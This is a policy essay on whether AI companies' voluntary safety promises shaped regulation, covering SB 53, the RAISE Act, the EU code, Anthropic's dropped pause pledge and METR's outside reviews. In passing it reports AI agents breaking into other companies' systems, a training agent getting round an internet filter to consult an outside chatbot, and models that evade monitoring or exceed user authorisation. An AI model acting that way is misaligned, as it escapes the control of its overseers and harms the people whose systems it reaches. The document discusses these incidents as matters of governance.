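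The ten topics do not include a rule for stopping, although the Seoul pledge and most companies' frameworks already had one. A company must follow such a rule if its framework includes one, but it can leave the rule out.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter in some ways. One California Assembly analysis describes a requirement, absent from the final law, for outside auditors to check from 2030 whether companies followed their own protocols. According to a later Assembly analysis, amendments also exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. But the final law is stricter in its definition of a catastrophic risk, which lowered the threshold from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50.

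The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's sales for any company subject to it, since all of them have more than $500 million in revenue. With the 40 per cent chance of detection in the earlier illustration, that fine would add only $0.4 million to the expected cost of breaking a promise.

The law could still matter by changing the other figures. Employees who report a breach now have some legal protection, which should make detection more likely. Customers and officials may also take it more seriously if OpenAI breaks the law than if it breaks a promise. Withdrawing a promise is now a little more awkward because the company has to explain itself in public, but the law allows 30 days for this. As the law is written, a company could weaken its framework, release a model under the weaker version the next day, and publish the change and the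 explanation almost a month later.

### New York and the European Union

Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's law follows it closely. The state's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments removed the ban and replaced much of the text with California's duty to publish a framework and follow it. But New York added a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a supervisory office inside the state's financial regulator. The act takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

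The European Union also adopted the safety framework, but put a stronger law behind it. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show this some other way. The code, as quoted by METR (2025), requires signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as going beyond best practice. A Californian company only has to describe how it incorporates best practice. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover under the act.

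In all three places, legislators or regulators copied a document that companies had invented. New York's legislators also wanted to limit what companies may release, but lost that provision before the law took effect.

### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation under SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework required such a model to have safeguards against misalignment (acting against its developers' intentions), and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

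OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that were both highly capable at hacking and able to work on their own for long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do the latter. It also said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

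Before SB 53, a company that found its own promise ambiguous could settle the question by saying what it had meant. Under SB 53, a court could decide instead, but only if the attorney general brings a case. The attorney general did not bring one against OpenAI, so the company's reading stood.

In May, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law, while the new document applies the relevant parts to particular legal obligations. OpenAI names the new document as its official framework under SB 53. It also serves as the public summary of the framework that the European code requires.

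| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to severe risks | Meeting legal requirements in California and the EU |
| Ratings | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Subjects | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Status in California | Voluntary | OpenAI must comply with it |

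OpenAI has therefore kept its more ambitious promises in the document that California does not oblige it to follow. The state's ban on misleading statements still covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could challenge a false claim in the Preparedness Framework or even in a blog post. He could also cite OpenAI's statement that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". But a company that departs from a voluntary document, without having misled anyone about it, faces less legal risk than one that departs from its official framework.

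In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of three more violations of the law. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and had instead rated the models under the Preparedness Framework.

For cyberattacks, readers can work out the missing tier because OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and the definition of Critical is almost the same as the description of Tier 3. Loss of control has no equivalent rating from which to infer a tier. A model reaches Tier 2 in that category if it can reliably evade several detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI released Astra less than two months after the Hugging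 Face attack, and outsiders could have learned from a tier how far the company thought it could still supervise the new model.

The wording of the document gives OpenAI some defence. OpenAI promises to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls the tiers for loss of control exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement. It also does not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. But the document states that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and SB 53 requires a company to publish a summary of the assessments it made under its framework. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have published the result. If it did not, it has to explain why an assessment would not have been appropriate or practicable for its most capable model.

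OpenAI did not answer this argument in its reply to Forlini. It said it was "confident" that it complied, that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation, and that the newer document "explains how those safety and security practices align" with regulation. But under SB 53 the newer document is a set of rules the company must follow, not just an explanation of its practices. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thinks obeying those rules is the least a company could be asked to do, because "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." This response also scores a 1.

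The Midas Project's complaint depended on the law in more than one way. The European code lists loss of control among the risks that companies must assess, and California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework has no such category. So critics could quote OpenAI's words about loss of control against it mainly because two governments had required it to address the subject.

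### Why California sued under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 against anyone. In a press release about his subpoena to OpenAI, he said his department was monitoring the industry's compliance with California's laws in general. The front of his November complaint against OpenAI lists only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute, not SB 53. The state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support its Unfair Competition Law claim, because that law forbids unlawful business practices.

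The older laws were probably easier to use than SB 53. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, and most of SB 53's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, and the state would have to prove that this had materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception claim under the older laws needs no such proof, and good faith is no defence to it, though it can excuse a false statement under SB 53.

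Only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties, so private groups have to use other laws. On 12 November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's models, under the Unfair Competition Law. The opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) rely more on the companies' warnings than on their promises. The plaintiffs quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, and a statement to investors in which Anthropic doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. They argue that companies that say such things and cannot reliably control their systems should have to stop.

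With no case brought under SB 53 in eleven months, companies in 2026 could not learn from any decision what penalty a breach would bring or how a court would read an ambiguous framework. The lack of cases does not show that the law has failed, because regulators often begin with warnings and the attorney general may be investigating privately.

### Promises offered in place of law

The federal government at first seemed to be doing much the same as California. In October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold California later adopted. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The voluntary commitments had led to a binding rule,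 but it lasted only fifteen months because it was an executive order and not a statute.

In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow a safety protocol, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Wiener defended the bill by saying that it required large AI companies to do what they had already committed to do. This is a clear example of rhetorical entrapment, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had signed both joint pledges and Wiener was asking them to accept the same thing as law.

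OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Three of the four companies did badly, judged by their response to a bill that would require what they had promised. But the bill also went beyond their promises, by requiring audits and allowing the state to sue, for example.

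The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, whatever they were used for, and might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and asked a group of experts to advise on what to do next. If voluntary commitments had displaced the bill, one would expect Newsom or his advisers to have said that companies were already dealing with the problem. His published reasons did not mention the commitments, though he may have had others. After the veto, Wiener complained that the voluntary commitments were unenforceable and rarely worked out well for the public.

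A year later Newsom signed SB 53. The legislators cite his experts' report in the findings. The law requires developers to write and follow a framework, but it leaves out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on dangerous releases. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, saying it would formalise practices the company already followed and warning that without a law companies might cut back their safety programmes to compete. This reasoning fits a company that already bears the cost of a promise and wants its rivals to bear it too.

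In August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, instead wrote to Newsom asking that California treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the European code or had a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI said this would avoid a patchwork of conflicting state rules, which is a reasonable concern for a company that sells the same model everywhere. But companies enter both arrangements voluntarily. Critics replied that California would have no way to check or enforce compliance, and that a company could follow the European code in Europe while selling less carefully tested models to Californians.

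Lehane's letter is probably the clearest case in this record of a company offering a promise in place of a legal duty. The proposal mostly failed. The final law allows a similar substitution only for incident reports, and only if the state has found the federal standard at least roughly equivalent to its own.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is better evidence for substitution. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that Trump met the leaders of the largest AI companies to sign voluntary safety standards, in which the companies commit to "robust internal controls". The signatories came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Associated Press reported that Trump said the companies were agreeing to "self-police", and that the accord provides for an external auditor and a committee of each company's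 board. SB 53 requires neither. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court, and on the same day he promised never to "stifle" AI.

Trump offered the accord when the government was under unusual pressure to act on AI. AI agents had broken into other companies' computers, and the heads of the leading companies had called for a slower pace. Forlini reported that Altman had asked for federal regulation two weeks earlier. Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general had written to Congress to urge immediate regulation of large AI models. Egorov and Harstad's model predicts that self-regulation does the most harm at times like this, when the government might otherwise act.

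Even so, the accord probably did not change Trump's mind. CBS News notes that in 2025 he had signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, so he opposed binding limits well before the companies signed anything in 2026. If they had refused, he would most likely have done nothing, or something equally voluntary. The accord may have had more influence on members of Congress, who could now tell worried constituents that the companies had agreed to outside audits. This would be easy to confirm if members cited the accord when dropping or delaying a bill, but there is no well-known example so far.

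### Party politics and the order of events

| Date | Event | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | First White House commitments | No |
| October 2023 | Biden's order requires reports on the largest models | Yes |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | No law |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Rule removed |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Yes |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws; Hochul signs the RAISE Act | Yes, in New York from 2027 |
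| September 2026 | White House accord | No |

In this sequence, voluntary promises did not consistently lead to either law or complacency. Two of the binding measures, Biden's order and SB 53, followed voluntary promises and copied parts of them. A new president ended the one federal rule because he disliked it, not because companies had made safety promises.

Party affiliation could explain most of the table. Democrats held the White House when it issued the reporting rule, and they govern California and New York. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that both of the bill's sponsors were Democrats and that the final Senate vote was 29 to 8. If so, the voluntary promises hardly mattered, since Democratic governments would have regulated anyway and Trump would not have.

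Party explains why Washington and California took different approaches after January 2025, but not why California rejected one bill and accepted another a year later, under the same governor and much the same Democratic majority in the legislature. It also doesn't explain why Hochul, a Democrat, removed the ban on dangerous releases from a bill that a Democratic legislature had passed. Not all Republicans oppose state regulation. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Republican attorneys general are among those suing OpenAI over ChatGPT.

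Whether governors accepted bills or rejected or narrowed them depended mostly on how much the bills demanded. Governors signed laws that required companies to publish and follow their own frameworks, and removed or vetoed provisions that would have let the state decide which models were too dangerous to release. The industry's economic importance may explain much of this. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that AI-related companies in California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The boom was smaller in 2024 and 2025, but the governors could foresee its growth.

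The voluntary frameworks probably influenced what the laws require more than whether they exist. Wiener introduced SB 1047 before the Seoul summit, when few companies had published a framework, so California was likely to attempt some law without them. By the time of SB 53, legislators could take from the frameworks a requirement that the leading companies could not easily call unworkable. Without the frameworks, California might have passed a law with weaker duties, seen a second bill vetoed, or imposed standards of its own. Critics of voluntary promises care about the last possibility, but it seems the least likely of the three, given what happened to SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act.

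SB 53 is also less secure than an ordinary statute. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law would cease to apply if Congress overrode state AI legislation. Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. If a later attempt succeeded and Congress did not replace the state laws, companies would still have the frameworks they wrote for California and could go back to following them voluntarily.

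## Do companies respond to scrutiny by promising less?

SB 53 obliges a company to follow its own framework but leaves most of the content to the company, so a cautious legal department has a reason to keep the framework thin. Companies had a similar incentive before the law, because critics can accuse a company of breaking a promise only if it made one. A company that has watched critics quote its rivals' promises back at them may decide to promise little, use vague words, or include an escape clause. If most companies do that, critics will eventually have no promises worth quoting. In the earlier worked model, a harsher penalty for breaking a promise does not make a company keep it if the penalty for withdrawing is small, because the company can withdraw instead.

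Anthropic is the best company to test this on. It made what Gallagher calls the strongest safety commitment of any leading developer, then dropped the central part of it in February 2026.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* quotes Anthropic later describing the policy more firmly, as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

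Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such sentence. It separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They now include protecting model weights against the most capable state-backed thieves, which the old policy had required at higher levels of capability.

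Anthropic still promises to delay a model in some circumstances, which depend on whether anyone has a "highly capable" model. This means a model that could bring about two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
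| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained catastrophic risk | To match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation.

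Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to *TIME*, saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism. He denied that this was a U-turn. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before suffering that kind of harm from keeping it.

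Critics replied that a pledge to pause is most useful when competitors are racing, so a pledge that lapses in a race is worth little. Williams and Freund add that an actual pause would have shown governments that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. Few people will react the same way if Anthropic publishes a report concluding that the risk is too high and explaining why it is releasing the model anyway. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now thought no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

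Williams and Freund nevertheless came to support the new version. They reasoned that Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use an existing escape clause, or drop it openly. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. Dropping a pledge openly is better than keeping one that nobody intends to honour. But they assume the company's unwillingness to pause is fixed, and one purpose of a public pledge is to make a pause easier to defend to investors.

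Futurism also pointed out that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on the day of the announcement and threatened to cut Anthropic off unless it relaxed its limits on military use. The timing is probably a coincidence, because that dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the scaling policy doesn't cover.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic's old pledge allowed exceptions from the start. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote in the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version went further, saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

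In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, to announce any adjustment, and to remain more protective than the rival. Google wrote in its own framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

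Williams and Freund describe the 2026 change as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could loosen them if its rivals were lax. Now it starts from looser safeguards and tightens them if its rivals are strict or if it has a clear lead. The two rules might lead to much the same result if everyone knew exactly what everyone else was doing, but they don't, and Anthropic says that in many cases it will lack the information to tell which situation applies. When that happens, the looser safeguards now stay in place, whereas the strict ones would have stayed under the old rule.

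If every developer has such a clause, the least careful company near the frontier can set the standard for all of them. Anthropic had earlier offered to slow down if every rival did. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer recalls describing that offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

Conditional promises can still work. Governments have often agreed to give up weapons only if their adversaries do the same, which gives each side a reason to comply. But those treaties usually come with inspectors. An AI company that promises to match its competitors' safety needs somebody it trusts to tell it how safe they are, and until recently nobody outside the companies had the access to do that.

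### The July 2026 index

Anthropic was not the only company to retreat. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel to grade AI companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven academics and campaigners graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using a questionnaire and public evidence up to 3 June. Reviewers choose their own weights, and the institute averages their grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported which companies had answered the questionnaire.

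| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | D- | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D | No |
| xAI | D | F | D | D | No |
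| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | D- | No |

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds, and that some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this "moving goalposts". Axios noted that the institute has long favoured aggressive action on AI risk and that several panellists share its worries, so the low grades partly reflect demanding judges. But the finding about pause pledges doesn't depend on the judges' standards, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new documents.

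The index also counts against the simplest version of the objection, because five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The reviewers complained that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits, and a clear statement of who decides. So the leading companies were writing more about safety than before but committing to less.

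### Three reasons to retreat

A company might weaken a promise because it fears that outsiders will hold it to the text, because keeping the promise puts it at a disadvantage to competitors, or because it has learned that it drafted the rule badly. Somebody who wants the promise to survive would respond differently to each cause, though a single revision can have all three.

The best evidence that companies fear being held to what they write comes from their response to SB 53. According to Gallagher, Anthropic did not offer its scaling policy as its framework under the law. Instead, just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which she describes as much thinner, with risk tiers that have no binding safeguards attached. In the introduction to version 3.0 of the scaling policy, Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important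 measures and deal with legal requirements elsewhere. This is a sensible way to organise documents, but it also keeps the detailed promises out of the attorney general's reach. OpenAI made the same arrangement in May.

There is less evidence that fear of critics ended the pause pledge. Anthropic has not said so, though a company would be unlikely to admit it. Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, in which the company explains every three to six months how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. A company mainly worried about embarrassment would not volunteer such reports.

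Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Staff had a reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had might halt the company. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but a strict promise can still make a company's own safety assessments less trustworthy, even if no outsider ever quotes the promise.

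Companies most often cite competition as their reason for weakening pledges. Kaplan's interview and the policy itself both give this reason, and Firstpost quotes a statement in which Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It is also the most comfortable reason, since it puts the fault on others. Still, four competing companies weakened the same kind of pledge, and a shared pressure explains that better than a drafting mistake at one of them. Gallagher also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors funding enormous training runs would not tolerate the cost.

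Some delays were still possible despite competition, however. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk" of its lead. If that is right, Anthropic gave up part of its lead to delay a model in the same months it said it could no longer promise such delays.

Anthropic did learn that some of its rules were badly drafted. In 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had chosen was dangerous enough to justify them. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, after finding that frequent testing was making the tests worse. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says that its models now pass most of the quick tests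 of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but that the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time the trial finished. The most demanding security standard posed a different problem, because the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had called it "currently not possible".

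These are good reasons to rewrite a threshold, but they don't explain why Anthropic removed the consequence of crossing one. It could have published clearer thresholds and kept the pause. It says it considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That suggests the real obstacle was the competitive disadvantage of complying alone. Drafting problems probably explain the new thresholds, competition probably explains the missing pause, and legal caution probably explains the second document.

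### What withdrawing the pledge cost Anthropic

Anthropic seems to have faced only minor consequences for the change. It had a few days of hostile headlines. The index reviewers advised it to reverse what they called its "walk-back", but they gave it the same C+ as before and kept it in first place. The scaling policy is not Anthropic's official framework under SB 53, so the state's requirement to justify material changes probably did not apply. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq in November.

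Anthropic's later promises are less credible, at least among people who follow the subject. That may matter more in future than it has so far, because Anthropic often asks governments and rivals to trust what it says about danger.

The withdrawn pledge would have come due within the year. Williams and Freund note that the definition of a "highly capable" model, two years of progress in one year, is how Anthropic had previously measured one of its most serious thresholds. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Under the old policy, Anthropic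 would probably have had to protect its model weights against theft by hostile states, or else pause. Under the new one, it mostly has to pursue security goals it set for itself and report on them.

Later that month Anthropic announced a pause anyway. In a 30 November post quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors.

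The old policy would have required a pause for roughly these reasons, but Anthropic chose the length of this delay and decides when it ends. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. It concedes that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

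### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

After months of incidents and bad publicity, the two most criticised companies promised more, which is the clearest evidence against the objection. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman matched the pledge for OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's wider call to slow down, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

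OpenAI's programme fell short of the employee-like access Altman had described. Anthropic came closer, announcing on 15 October that six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams. Staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models.

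Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the terms on publication. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may publicly describe the removals and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the removed information. Other evaluators have more restrictive terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

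CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Reuters had reported the dispute days before the announcement, so the publicity may have helped. The report also notes that the companies still choose their own reviewers.

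This rates a 3 on the response scale, since Anthropic gave the evaluators access. It is less clear how much of that is due to the pledge, because outside review was already growing. In February Anthropic had promised to work towards public reviews of its Risk Reports, and by March METR (2026) had read an unredacted version of the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. The policy that included this promise had also dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic disclosed more than the policy required, since it made outside review compulsory only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models.

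The pledge may well have improved the terms. On 5 November METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that this work had begun well before the September pledge and was not part of it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this study. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, though withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead.

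Even so, METR could tell readers how much was missing and publish its own conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, and Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

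Five days after METR's reports, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. It might have told them even without the reports, since it was about to sell shares and its previous filing had said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. But METR could make its argument only because Anthropic had published a specific threshold and let outsiders see the evidence.

### OpenAI's delays

OpenAI slowed its own work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Reuters reported that it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls. On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in the reinforcement-learning training that prepares its latest models for release. It later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had also held back its largest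 planned training run of that kind until 28 August. The limited release began on 3 September.

These delays match the Preparedness Framework's rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development. OpenAI also acted before deciding whether Astra qualified, which is more cautious than waiting. But the delays came within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, so the framework probably had more influence on which work stopped than on whether any work stopped.

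The second delay is harder to attribute to a promise. In late September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorised. The Preparedness Framework has no category for that failure. A more obvious cause was an incident on 20 September when, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models.

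OpenAI was also facing Florida's lawsuit and a California investigation by then. Altman had said publicly two weeks earlier that companies needed to slow down, so releasing a model with a known fault of this kind would have looked very bad. This is an example of Elster's consistency constraint, but the constraint depended on a statement Altman had made under pressure from the same incidents.

Incidents and legal threats therefore explain the timing of these steps better than earlier promises do. The promises help to explain the form the steps took, since OpenAI had a Critical level to invoke and Anthropic had already begun to work with METR. The dates also suggest that the objection applies in quiet periods. Anthropic dropped its pledge when Washington opposed regulation and no AI agent had made the news by breaking into another company. Anthropic and OpenAI promised more after July, when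 saying nothing had become risky. If attention fades, they may promise less again, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October has probably made its staff less willing to object.

### Who pays for promising

The penalty for hypocrisy falls more heavily on companies that are more open. METR could report that Anthropic had redacted most of the useful evidence because Anthropic had let METR see it. Nobody can write the equivalent report about Mistral or DeepSeek. Gallagher calls Anthropic's case the most important of those she examined, though "not because it's the worst". The four non-profits that sued five AI companies in November based much of their case on frank statements by Amodei and others about the danger.

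Z.ai and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and in July 2026 the index reviewers were still asking each of them to publish a full safety framework. That is a clearer breach than Anthropic's revision, but it has received far less coverage.

Some of the attention on Anthropic and OpenAI is justified. They build the most capable models, and their agents caused incidents, so they would attract more attention even if they published nothing. Google is a fairer comparison with Anthropic, because it also competes at the frontier. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's delay and its call for legislation brought accusations that it wanted to control its competitors.

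The index partly corrects the imbalance by giving low marks for missing evidence. The four companies that did not answer the questionnaire all received a D- or an F. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, since its customers decide which safety controls to add. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and that more than half now answer the questionnaire. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and its F has not visibly harmed DeepSeek.

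Critics could also treat an openly announced revision less harshly than a breach that someone else uncovered, much as Andrew Critch wants them to reward reformative hypocrisy. Williams and Freund suggest that companies could regain some trust by making small, unconditional promises. Anthropic could commit a minimum number of staff to its safety goals, or require board approval for any model above a certain capability level. Neither promise would burden the company enough to make competition a good excuse for withdrawing it.

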